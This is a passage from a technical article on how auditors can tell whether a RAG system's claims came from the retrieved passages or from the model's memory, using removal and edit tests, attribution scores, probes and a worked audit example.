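They used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state in one run with the same part from another run. Their version works as follows:

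1. The model answers a question with a relevant document in its input. For example, the question asks for the capital of Uganda, and the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The researchers record the model's activations, the numbers its components produce.
2. The model answers the same question with a distractor, an unrelated fact in a sentence of the same form. The instructions tell it to cite the document if it is relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.
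3. The researchers copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, or the reverse, and let the model continue.
4. They measure how much this changes the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence with a full stop.

They express the change as a fraction of the difference between the two original runs:

score = (patched − distractor) / (relevant − distractor)

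Each term is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. Suppose this difference is +4 with the relevant document and −4 with the distractor. If patching one component in the distractor run raises the difference to 0, the score is 4/8, or 0.5, so the patch restored half of the preference for citing.

The results suggest that a match between names is an important trigger for the citation. In the Uganda example, one of the model's earliest components processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries that information to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the activation at that word in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. The activation seems to mark that the document mentions the subject of the question.

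Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but no component could produce a citation on its own. Van Dort and Heuss think several conditions must all hold before the model cites, which would explain why citations are easy to disrupt and hard to induce.

Van Dort and Heuss report that the model's internal representation of the answer, here "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on its decision to cite the document. We might expect that representation to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a separate process may produce the citation, running alongside the one that produces the answer.

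The evidence for separate processes is mixed. The paper also describes signals from earlier layers coming together at the answer's position just before the model cites, so that position has some relevance to the citation. The researchers didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. When they amplified the citation components by 20% on questions like the Uganda one, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on its answers. But amplifying the same components on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so the components evidently affect more than citations.

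The choice of distractors also makes it hard to tell what the model is responding to. A relevant document both mentions Uganda and gives its capital, while a randomly chosen distractor will usually do neither. The comparison was therefore likely to highlight the name, whether or not the model also checks for the answer. If the model cited a sentence about Uganda's coffee exports for "Kampala", that would be much stronger evidence that a matching name is enough, because the sentence mentions Uganda without giving its capital.

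*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies activation patching to computer code, warns that results can vary with the pair of prompts, how researchers construct the contrast, and which measure they use. Van Dort and Heuss studied one 8-billion-parameter model and gave it a single document as input. They also restricted the patching to questions that share one sentence template and on which the model clearly cited in one run and not in the other. A study like this can show that such a citation mechanism exists in one model, but not how common it is or whether it also determines which passage the model cites when five passages all mention the right name.

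The HotpotQA test offers a little evidence beyond the template. Amplifying the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components seem to affect citations there too, but they account for very little of what it takes to cite several documents correctly.

Another study of model internals, *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), examined two Llama models, including the one van Dort and Heuss used, at the moment they wrote a citation number. It measured the activity of the feed-forward layers, the parts of the model most closely associated with stored facts. This activity was stronger when the cited document supported the claim than when it didn't, which complicates the idea that memory makes citations worse.

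Dassen and colleagues interpret this as memory confirming what the model has read. The same pattern could appear if the model had recalled a familiar fact and then cited a document that happened to agree with it. Their labels record only whether the document supports the claim, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The size of a layer's output is also a crude measure of recall, because these layers have other functions.

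## Evidence that does bear on origin

To find out where a claim came from, researchers need data about the run that produced it. They can change the passages and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal states while it answers. Abbas and colleagues inserted a false number into the passages, and Wallat and colleagues planted words from the answer. Removing the passages is a simpler change.

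### Removing the passages

In a removal test, the tester asks a question with the retrieved passages and again without them, keeping everything else the same. If the claim appears only when the passages are there, something in them caused it to appear.

Probabilities make the comparison more precise. Suppose one passage states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and another that a small museum opened in 1994. A model might give the two answers with these invented probabilities:

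| Input | Probability of "Berlin" | Probability of "1994" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and passage | 99.9% | 95% |
| Question only | 97% | 5% |

In 1,000 runs with the passage, the model would write "Berlin" about 999 times, and in 1,000 runs without it, about 970 times. Only about 29 of the 999 answers would therefore depend on the passage. For the museum, about 900 of 950 would, so an answer of "1994" very probably depended on the passage. A tester who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by running the prompt many times with the passage and many times without it.

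Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, ran this comparison on 200 HotpotQA questions with the model Qwen-3 8B and five passages per question. The model answered 116 questions (58%) correctly with the passages and 44 (22%) without them. So at least 72 of the 116 questions it answered correctly with the passages were ones it got wrong without them. The totals don't show whether the passages made any difference for the other 44.

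The main experiment removed a single passage, where possible one that the model reported using and that the dataset marks as evidence. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 28.5%. Replacing the passage with an unhelpful one had almost the same effect (27.0%), while duplicating the original left accuracy at 58.5%. The drop therefore seems to come from losing the information, since other changes to the prompt did much less harm. With GPT-5.2, on 100 questions, removal lowered accuracy from 69% to 48%.

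A removal test can exaggerate how much a model needed its passages. Jain and Vedam's prompt told the model to use only the provided context. When they removed an article about Brown County, Kansas, the model's answer to a question about the county's population changed from 9,984 to "Unknown". The model may not have known the figure, or it may have known it and written "Unknown" because of the instruction. A change to a refusal is therefore weaker evidence that the model needed the passage than a change to a different answer. The tester can tell the model to answer from its own knowledge when there are no passages, but this changes the prompt as well as the passages.

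### Removing one passage at a time

A tester can test which passage mattered by removing each one in turn, a method called leave-one-out. It fails when two passages contain the same information. If two passages date the museum to 1994, the model may still give that date with 95% probability when either one is removed, and the probability may fall to 5% only when both are removed. A tester using leave-one-out would conclude that neither passage mattered.

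Jain and Vedam found seven real cases like this among 51 questions for which the system had retrieved at least two supporting passages. In these cases, removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. One question asked for a book series, and the model could identify it from the article on *Animorphs* or from the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. With both removed, it named a different series.

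Testing every combination would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With six passages, there are 63 ways to remove one or more of them.

### When to credit retrieval

In their November 2026 survey of retrieval-augmented generation, Tang and colleagues set two conditions for crediting a correct answer to retrieval:

1. The model could not have answered correctly without the evidence.
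2. The supplied evidence changed its answer.

The first condition requires more than one failed attempt, since a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right the next time. A correct answer from a model given the ideal documents is not enough either, because, as Tang and colleagues note, the model may still be using what it already knew.

They describe a test called *CounterMem*, by Baklanov, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), that addresses these conditions directly. It keeps the system's configuration fixed and either removes the retrieved evidence or supplies evidence that contradicts it, then checks whether the answer changes. The two changes complement each other, because removal tests whether the model needs the evidence and contradiction tests whether it will follow it. Suppose the original answer is "Berlin" and the contradictory passage names Bonn:

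| Answer without evidence | Answer with contradictory evidence | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or none | Bonn | The model needed the evidence and follows it |
| Berlin | Bonn | The model can recall the answer but follows a passage that conflicts with it |
| Berlin | Berlin | The model relies on memory, at least when the passage looks wrong |
| None | Berlin | The model knows the answer but declines when it has no documents |

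In the second case, the origin of the original answer remains unknown, as it did for many claims in Abbas and colleagues' test.

The conditions are also stricter than causal grounding. An answer that the model read in a passage fails the first condition if the model could have recalled it anyway. This is reasonable for measuring how much retrieval improves a system, but an answer that fails may still have come from the passage.

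### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

If the model writes "Berlin" both with and without the passage, it may have ignored the passage or read it without needing it. The two explanations can predict exactly the same answers and probabilities, so this test can't distinguish them.

A changed answer in the removal test is therefore good evidence that the passages mattered, provided the tester has ruled out refusals and chance, but an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need them. *RePCS* presents a diagnostic that compares a run on the question alone with a run that also uses retrieval, to detect answers that bypass the retrieved evidence. Similar results in the two runs can identify answers the model was able to give without retrieval, but they don't prove that it bypassed the evidence.

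### Scoring every sentence with ContextCite

Context-attribution methods give each part of the context a score for its effect on the answer. ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, usually scores sentences. Once the model has answered, it works as follows:

1. The program deletes a random selection of sentences from the context. Each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. The model processes what is left, and the program records p, the probability that the model now gives to its original answer. The model doesn't write a new one.
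3. The program converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which suits a linear model badly, while log-odds have no limits.
4. After repeating this with other random selections, the program fits a linear model to the results:

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, and vⱼ is 1 if sentence j stayed and 0 if the program deleted it. The weight wⱼ is the sentence's score. The constant b estimates the log-odds of the answer with no context.

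The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. This works well because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random selections were enough to score a context of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs.

Random deletion also handles duplicates better than leave-one-out. With the two museum passages, the log-odds are about 2.9 if at least one passage stays and −2.9 if neither does, so leave-one-out gives each passage a score of zero. Fitting the linear model to all four combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives each passage a weight of about 2.9.

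The program can't delete what the model has stored in its weights, though. If the model learned the museum's date in training and gives it 95% probability even with no passages, the log-odds may be 2.9 for every combination of passages. Both passages then get a weight of zero, and b alone accounts for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasonably expect a statement recalled from training to receive no attribution. But a statement with no attribution may still have come from a passage, for the same reason that an unchanged answer may have.

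A high score can mislead too. In the earlier example, the passage about Berlin raised the probability from 97% to 99.9%, an increase of 3.4 in log-odds. The museum passage raised it from 5% to 95%, an increase of 5.9. On this scale the Berlin passage looks more than half as influential as the museum passage, although the model would nearly always have written "Berlin" without it. Anyone using these scores to judge origin should also look at the probabilities.

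*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by using a smaller model in place of the one that wrote the answer. A smaller model usually stores fewer facts, so it may need passages that the larger one could do without. Qi and colleagues use the model's internals to find the words in an answer that are sensitive to the context, then match those words to documents by estimating which parts of the input affected them. Their results agree closely with human attribution on a multilingual question set. But people can judge only which document supports an answer, so the agreement is better evidence that the method finds supporting documents than that it finds the ones the model used.

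### Attribution scores for facts the model already knows

The cybersecurity experiment by Trinh and colleagues, described earlier, dates from July 2026. They applied four attribution methods (ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley) to Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, each before and after the further training.

They first checked whether the methods picked out useful passages for the original models. They took the k passages with the highest scores and computed two measures from the share of questions answered correctly:

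sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top k) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no passages and 60% with all of them. With only the top passage it scores 55%, and with every passage except that one it scores 58%. Sufficiency is then 15/20, or 0.75, and necessity is 2/20, or 0.10. The top passage alone provides most of the benefit, but the others can largely replace it. The real results often showed the same pattern. On the largest model, the passage that ContextCite ranked first had a sufficiency of 0.57 and a necessity of only 0.07. Both measures divide by the total benefit of the context, so they become unreliable when that benefit is small.

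Next, the researchers compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after the further training. They used a measure of agreement that gives the most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about a third, so the lowest agreement was close to chance.

Some of that change may have nothing to do with what the models learned from the documents, because any further training alters a model and ContextCite's random deletions add noise. Training another copy on unrelated documents would have shown how much the rankings change anyway. As expected, the scores tended to fall after training for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which measure how the probability of the answer changes. They changed little for TokenShapley, which uses internal states.

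The near-chance result mentioned earlier, a best accuracy of 52%, came from a final test of whether the scores could identify passages the model had already trained on. The researchers' rules assumed that a relevant passage with little effect on the answer must be in the weights. With AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, they labelled a passage as context if it had more than an equal share of the total score, and as memory otherwise.

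The design of this last test may explain much of the failure. It included only questions that the model could answer without any passages after the further training. Removing any of the six passages might therefore change little, and the scores would then barely distinguish the three passages the model had seen from the three it had not.

Trinh and colleagues point to the methods' shared reliance on removing text, since deleting a passage doesn't delete what the model has learned. Estimating the effects of removal more accurately wouldn't solve this problem. ContextCite already predicts those effects well, and in Trinh and colleagues' tests on three other datasets, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 with the real effects.

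### Reading the source from internal states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts, from a model's internal states, whether the model is recalling an answer or reading it from the passage. It doesn't require removing anything. To train one, researchers need examples whose origin they already know.

Brink and colleagues built such a set, AttriWiki, from their test of which names in Wikipedia passages a model can supply unaided. They left the model only one possible source for each answer:

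1. If the model can supply the name, they delete every mention of it from the passage. The model then has to recall it.
2. If it can't, they leave the name in the passage and delete a different one. The model then has to read it.
3. They add an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called ..." and record the model's internal states as it completes the sentence.

This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of the three models. The best probes, which used the internal state at the last token of the name, reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, recall and reading). A simpler linear probe at the first token of the completion scored 0.91 to 0.92. The text-only classifiers scored only 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the probes' success but far from all of it.

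The linear probe also worked on other question sets without further training. It was right 92% to 99.6% of the time on SQuAD questions that the model could answer only from a passage, and 95.5% to 99.6% of the time on WebQuestions, which the model had to answer from memory.

### Does the probe work when both sources are available?

In all of this data, the answer appears in the input when the model reads it but not when the model recalls it. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the name the model is writing also appears in its input, as it nearly always does when the answer is supported. Brink and colleagues ran several further tests relevant to this possibility.

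One experiment paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs, and the probe classified 92% of the answers as recalled. It evidently doesn't label every answer contextual just because a passage is present. In a harder version, the unrelated paragraph contained the answer word for word. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to chance. The complex probe seems to rely heavily on repeated words, and the linear one relies on them to some extent. The answers' true origin is less certain in this version, because the model may sometimes have copied them from the unrelated paragraph.

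When the model could answer from either its memory or the passage, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually rely on the context when both sources contain the answer. That may be true, but nobody knows the origin of these answers, and a probe that detected only whether the answer appears in the input would produce a similar result.

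They also tested passages that contradict the model's memory, where you can tell from the answer which one the model used. The probe's macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, higher than that of an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. This is useful evidence that the probe works outside its training data. But an answer taken from a contradictory passage appears in the input and a recalled one doesn't, so this test also can't rule out that the probe only detects whether the answer appears in the input.

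One could check this by running the probe on answers with two possible sources and then replacing the fact in the passage. If the answers classified as contextual changed much more often than the others, the probe would be detecting something about the model's reliance on the passage. This still wouldn't settle the origin of each answer, since a model that relied on memory in the original run may follow the passage once the two conflict.

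A probe's accuracy matters a great deal if answers from memory are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 supported claims came from memory. A probe that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of claim would flag 95 of them and 45 claims from the context, so 68% of its flags would be correct. At 72% accuracy, it would flag 72 claims from memory and 252 from the context, and only 22% of its flags would be correct.

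Each language model also needs its own probe, and the tester needs access to the model's internal states. Brink and colleagues say the method works poorly on answers that don't contain a clear name.

### Comparing internal states with and without the passage

When a model would give the same text whether it read the answer or recalled it, no check on the output can show which it did. Yu and colleagues call this the "attribution blind spot." In May 2026, they proposed looking for the difference inside the model with a method called Computational Reality Monitoring. The name comes from psychology, where reality monitoring means distinguishing memories of things perceived from memories of things imagined.

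The method combines a removal test with a probe:

1. The model runs once with a passage in its input and once without it.
2. For each of a selected set of layers, the researchers subtract one internal state from the other.
3. They reduce each difference to a single number, which measures how far the state moved along the direction in which such differences vary most.
4. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

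The study tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages. The AUC, the same measure as the AUROC reported earlier for support checkers, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Features taken from the outputs alone averaged 0.58, also close to chance, which fits the idea of a blind spot.

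But the classifier predicts whether the passage was in the training data, not where an answer came from. A model can take its answer from a passage even if it also trained on that passage. If the passage is new to it, the model can still recall the fact from other training documents, as it could with Germany's capital. Yu and colleagues state that their method can't certify the source of any individual answer.

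Part of the signal is also unrelated to writing an answer. A classifier that used only the model's representation of the passage, with no comparison between runs, had a lower average AUC than the full method (0.76 against 0.84), but it did better on both Llama models.

The labels are a more serious problem. Yu and colleagues counted Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as unseen. But the models tested all date from 2024 and had probably trained on many of the later passages too. The classifier may instead be detecting a passage's age or topic. When the researchers matched the two groups more closely by topic, the AUC changed by less than 0.06 on the three models they checked. This makes topic a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out age.

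On another dataset, MIMIR, the method performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of text coming from different sources. That explanation is puzzling, because different sources would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. The groups may instead have been too similar for the classifier to distinguish.

### The evidence compared

Removing or editing the retrieved passages requires only control over the model's input. The other methods require the model's probabilities or internal states, which many commercial systems don't expose.

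| Evidence | Access needed | What it can show | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing all passages | Control of the input | A changed answer shows that the passages mattered | An unchanged answer may have been read but not needed |
| Removing one passage | Control of the input | A changed answer shows that this passage mattered | Another passage or the model's memory can replace it |
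| Replacing a fact in the passages | Control of the input | Whether the model follows the passages when they conflict with its memory | The model may behave differently when the two agree |
| Planting words from the answer | Control of the input | Whether matching words can move a citation | It tests the citation and leaves the origin of the claim open |
| ContextCite scores | Control of the input, and the probability of a given answer | Which sentences affect the probability of the answer | A passage can score near zero because the model already knows its content |
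| AttriWiki probe | Internal states, and training examples for each model | Whether the model's state resembles recall or reading | Nobody has checked it against known origins when both sources agree |
| Computational Reality Monitoring | Internal states from runs with and without the passage | Whether internal states differ, on average, for passages presumed to be in the training data | It doesn't identify the source of any single answer |

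## What an audit may conclude from a support score

One could reasonably object that an answer's origin doesn't matter. A reader who can confirm the claim in the cited passage has good reason to believe it, whether the model took it from the passage or recalled it. Someone who wants to know the capital of Germany learns it equally well from either Berlin answer.

For that reader, the objection is right. She believes the claim because of the passage, and the passage is as reliable as its publisher, however the model worked. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage that merely agrees with a claim gives the reader "evidence lacking confirmatory power". That is too strong, because a reader who finds a model's recalled claim in an encyclopedia still has the encyclopedia as evidence.

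Their worry does apply when a system looks for a source that fits its answer. Suppose the collection contains an old guideline that gives a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg and a newer one that gives 20 mg. A model that recalls 40 mg may cite the old guideline because it matches. A reader who opens it will find 40 mg and won't learn that the newer guideline exists. A model could also make this mistake by reading the wrong guideline, but choosing a source to fit an answer makes the mistake more likely.

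The objection is also about a single answer that a reader can check. But an auditor usually has to predict how a system will behave next month, on other documents, or after part of it breaks, and those predictions depend on where the system's answers come from.

### Correcting a document

Suppose there is only one guideline, and the operator corrects its dose from 40 mg to 20 mg. If the model reads the dose from the guideline, its next answer will be 20 mg. If it recalls the dose, it may keep answering 40 mg and cite the corrected page. A support check after the correction would catch this error, because the page no longer supports 40 mg. But the score from before the correction couldn't have predicted the error, because 40 mg would have passed whether the model read it or recalled it.

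An edit test can predict whether an answer will change when a passage is corrected, because the auditor makes the same kind of change and asks the question again. When the test is used to show where an answer came from, one weakness is that a model may behave differently when a passage contradicts its memory. That matters much less for predicting the effect of a correction, since a real correction creates the same contradiction. The auditor should still make the edits resemble real corrections, because models' answers follow large changes to a fact less often than small ones.

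### Broken retrieval behind correct answers

Correct answers can hide a fault in retrieval. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from a Singapore government agency, gives the example of a system that answers correctly despite retrieving irrelevant documents.

A support check would often catch that fault, because irrelevant documents don't support the answer. It can miss a fault that occurs after retrieval. Suppose a software update drops the passages before they reach the model, but the system still saves them in its retrieval log, where the checker reads them. The model then answers from memory. Its answers about well-known facts are still right and the logged passages still support them, so accuracy and support both look normal. The operator may not notice until someone asks about a private file.

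Saving the exact text that the model received would reveal this fault. IMDA also suggests running a system with and without one of its components. If the answers to a set of test questions are equally good with retrieval switched off, those questions can't be used to test whether retrieval works.

### From well-known facts to private files

Companies often test a system on public questions before using it on their own documents. Because the model may remember public facts, the results can overstate how well the system will work on those documents. In an invented example, a model finds the answer in the passages 80% of the time and, when it doesn't, recalls a public fact 75% of the time. It will answer 95% of public questions correctly (80% plus three-quarters of the remaining 20%), but only 80% of questions about private files, where it has nothing to recall. A support score would follow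 the same pattern if the passages usually contained the answer.

Tighidet and colleagues compared real documents with versions full of invented names and numbers and found that the loss depends on the kind of question. It was largest on questions that required an inference other than a calculation or a comparison of dates. With the invented documents, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did 15.7 percentage points worse on those questions but only 4.0 points worse on arithmetic questions. A test on famous subjects may therefore predict performance on simple lookups in a company's files fairly well, but performance on harder questions badly.

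### Decisions that must rest on an approved source

Suppose an insurer's system refuses a water damage claim and cites clause 12 of the policy, which excludes slow leaks. A support check addresses the question if a regulator asks only whether the policy permits the refusal. If the regulator asks whether the system based its decision on clause 12, the auditor needs to know whether a different clause would have changed the decision.

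Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested legal decisions in a similar way. They gave seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) the facts of a case and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the legal authority relied on, and a verdict. Then they changed the authority and kept the facts the same. For example, they asked whether a set of facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment.

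The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed much less consistently:

| Material | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed, by model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Court of Human Rights and US Supreme Court cases | The article or area of law in the question | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation in the question | 43.3–50.0% |
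| US court decisions, with five possible rulings to choose from | The name of the precedent in the text | 0.0–21.7% |

An unchanged verdict can be correct. If the facts violate neither article, the correct verdict is "no violation" both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the two correct verdicts differ. Five models changed their verdicts in 21.4% to 53.3% of the human rights cases and 33.3% to 66.7% of the Supreme Court cases.

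Even these figures don't show how often a model failed to use the authority, because a model can use the right article and still get the law wrong. Qwen3-8B was right on 89% of the human rights cases it answered in the main test. If it were equally accurate on both questions and its mistakes were independent, it would change its verdict about 80% of the time (79% with both verdicts right and 1% with both wrong), but it did so only 48% of the time. That suggests the article affected the verdict less than the model's explanation implied, though the second question may also have been harder for it.

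Some of the verdict changes had nothing to do with the authority. Rewording a human rights question without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Replacing the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing altered 10.0% to 51.7%, and for two of the five models the placeholder altered more verdicts than a real article did. Each test had only about 30 cases per model, so many of the confidence intervals are more than 20 percentage points wide.

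The researchers made the smallest change in the precedent test, where they replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe". Keeping the same ruling may be reasonable there, since the remaining text can contain everything needed to choose it. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name could be redundant without the model having ignored it.

The study shows that an auditor can't conclude that an authority determined the verdict just because it was named correctly. The study isn't evidence about memory, because it didn't involve retrieval and a verdict that doesn't depend on the named authority may depend on the facts of the case. For the insurer, the corresponding test would be to replace clause 12 with one that covers slow leaks and see whether the system still refuses the claim.

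### How official and industry guidance describes the score

Some official guidance defines the score in terms of origin but gives a method that measures support. IMDA describes a grounding score as measuring "the degree to which the output is based on the provided information", but its method is to check whether a statement in that information supports each statement in the output. It compares RAG to an open-book exam, in which a student can fail by finding the right chapter but not basing the answer on it. A student who already knew the answer would pass the check without reading the chapter, because the chapter would still support the answer.

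The same guidelines contain most of what an auditor would need to test where an answer came from. IMDA warns that "correct outputs may mask faults within the application pipeline" and recommends looking inside the system even when the results are good. The guidelines also describe KnowOrNot, a Singapore government tool that removes information from a knowledge base one piece at a time to see whether a model still tries to answer. The tool is meant to find models that answer when they should decline, but a correct answer after the removal would also suggest that the model can recall the removed fact.

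IMDA recommends testing for bias by editing the input and checking whether the decision changes. For example, a tester might change the gender on a CV, which should not affect the hiring recommendation. To test whether a system relies on a document, the tester would instead edit a relevant fact in the document and check that the answer changes.

Industry definitions tend to be more careful. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* defines groundedness as how well a response "aligns with the given context". In Microsoft's example, the context and the response both give Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, and the response scores 5 out of 5. Most language models could state her birthplace without the context, so even a perfect score can leave the answer's origin unknown. Databricks also accurately describes its *RetrievalGroundedness judge* as assessing whether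 a response is "factually supported by the provided context".

DSK (2025), the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, says RAG improves accuracy and traceability, for instance by helping to provide content that people can check. That is fair if "traceability" means that a reader can find a source for a claim, but finding a source does not establish how the system reached the claim.

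Tang and colleagues write in a research survey that "citation accuracy alone cannot establish that the cited passage caused the response". In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance by March 2026 and described consistent practices for valid AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Wording for an audit report

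*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) proposes a useful discipline for any AI evaluation, which is to write down the exact claim and then ask whether the evidence supports it. Suppose a checker accepts 920 of a system's 1,000 claims. On the strength of that score, an audit report may write:

- "The checker found that the cited passages supported 920 of 1,000 claims. We used [name and version] with a cutoff of 0.5."
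- "If the checker's verdicts are right, anyone who accepts the cited passages would have to accept these 920 claims."
- "The checker found no support for 80 claims, which we recommend that a person review."

The sentences on the left below go further than the score allows:

| Faulty wording | Corrected wording |
| --- | --- |
| "The system took 92% of its claims from the retrieved passages." | "The cited passages supported 92% of the claims. We did not test where the claims came from." |
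| "The model answered from memory in the other 8%." | "The checker found no support for 8% of the claims. The model may have recalled them or misread a passage, or the checker may be wrong." |
| "92% of the claims are true." | "The cited passages supported 92% of the claims. We did not check whether the passages are true." |
| "Operators can correct an answer by correcting its source." | "We did not test whether answers change when their sources change." |
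| "The score shows that retrieval is working." | "The logged passages supported 92% of the claims. We did not confirm that the passages reached the model or that it needed them." |
| "The system will perform equally well on internal files." | "The score applies to the public questions in our test. We have not tested internal files." |
| "The system refused the claim because of clause 12." | "Clause 12 supports the refusal. We did not test whether the decision depended on it." |

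In some of the corrected sentences, the auditor admits to not having run a test. If the missing result matters to the client, the auditor should run the test rather than rely on the disclaimer.

Saved answers and support scores aren't enough to determine whether a claim came from the retrieved passage or the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tested whether the probabilities their models assigned with the passages in the input could reveal claims from memory. On five of the six models, the model's confidence in the disputed number was no better than chance at separating these from claims based on the context. The useful signal came from the model's predictions without the passages, so an auditor needs to be able to run the system again.

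### A worked audit

The following numbers are illustrative. An auditor collects 1,000 claims from a system that puts retrieved passages in the model's input, and 920 pass the support check. The auditor then estimates how many of the 920 came from memory:

1. The auditor asks the question behind each of the 920 claims with no passages in the input. The model gives the same correct answer for 600 and fails on 320.
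2. The auditor draws a random sample of 200 from the 600, replaces the relevant fact throughout the passages, and asks again. The model keeps its old answer in 50 cases and gives the new one in 150.
3. The model kept its answer in 50 of 200 cases, or 25%. Applied to all 600 claims, that gives an estimate of 150 claims from memory.
4. The auditor assumes that none of the 320 claims came from memory, because the model couldn't answer those questions without the passages. The total is still 150, which is 16% of the 920 claims that passed.

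Because the 25% comes from a sample, it needs a confidence interval. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 19.5% to 31.4%. Among the 600 claims, that is 117 to 189, or about 13% to 21% of the 920. (The sample covers a third of the 600 claims. If the auditor cares only about this particular set, a correction for that narrows the range to roughly 121 to 179.)

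The interval covers only the luck of the draw. The estimate also depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the edit shows where the original answer came from. The auditor treats the 50 unchanged answers as coming from memory and the 150 changed ones as coming from the passages. This estimate of answers from memory will be too high if the model used the passage originally but rejected an implausible edit, and too low if it originally recalled the answer but followed the edit.

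The auditor also assumes that every edit gives a clear result. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, about a fifth of the cases didn't. Suppose 50 of the 200 answers stayed the same, 110 changed to the new fact and 40 did neither. Depending on how many of those 40 came from memory, the share from memory could be from 25% to 45%, or 150 to 270 claims, even before sampling error.

The assumption that none of the 320 claims came from memory is probably close but not exact. A model can fail once and succeed on another attempt, and a passage can help it recall something it otherwise couldn't. In the data of Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number for 6 of 205 claims that it couldn't produce without passages, or 2.9%. At that rate, about 9 more claims among the 320 would have come from memory, bringing the total to 159, or 17%. The auditor could also edit the passages for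 some of these claims. If all the answers in a sample of 60 changed, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 19 claims.

### Why the two groups need separate results

The report should give the 600 and the 320 separately, because the overall 16% depends heavily on how many questions the model could already answer. Suppose a second system uses the same model and behaves the same way, but the model can answer only 100 of its 920 supported claims without passages. A quarter of those 100 would come from memory, so the overall figure would be 3% (25 of 920). The second system would look far more reliant on its documents only because it was asked different questions.

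Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 29 of 220 cases (13.2%) for claims it could produce without passages, but in only 2.9% of cases for claims it could not. The overall rate of 8.2% therefore describes neither group well.

The evidence about origin is also of different strength in each group:

| Claims that passed the support check | Number | Likely origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't answer without the passages | 320 (35%) | The passages |
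| The model can answer alone, and would keep its answer after an edit | About 150 (16%) | Memory |
| The model can answer alone, but would follow an edit | About 450 (49%) | Unresolved |

The estimate of 150 counts the last group as coming from the passages, but the tests don't establish this. The tests do show that the model would probably follow a correction to the document, which may be all an operator needs to know.

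An audit should also report separate support rates for questions the model could and couldn't answer alone. Suppose the auditor also asks the model, without passages, the questions behind the 80 unsupported claims, and it answers only 10 correctly. The support rate is then 600 out of 610, or 98%, where the model could answer alone, and 320 out of 390, or 82%, where it couldn't. For a company that wants to use the system on private files, 82% is a better guide than the overall 92%.

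An audit report could then read: "The cited passages supported 920 of 1,000 claims. Without the passages, the model could not answer the questions behind 320 of these claims but could answer those behind the other 600. We edited the passages for a sample of 200 of the 600, and the model kept its old answer in 50 cases. We estimate that about 150 of the 920 claims came from memory (95% interval 117 to 189, assuming that the edits reveal where an answer came from and that none of the 320 came from memory)."

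### Knowing how many without knowing which

The audit estimates how many claims came from memory but doesn't identify most of them. A client may want a warning label on each claim that came from memory, which would require a detector that works on individual claims without editing every passage.

Abbas and colleagues worked out when such a detector would be worth using. Let c be the cost of missing a claim from memory, measured in units of the cost of a false warning. A correct warning then saves c and a false one costs 1. Warnings pay off on average only if:

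precision > 1 / (1 + c)

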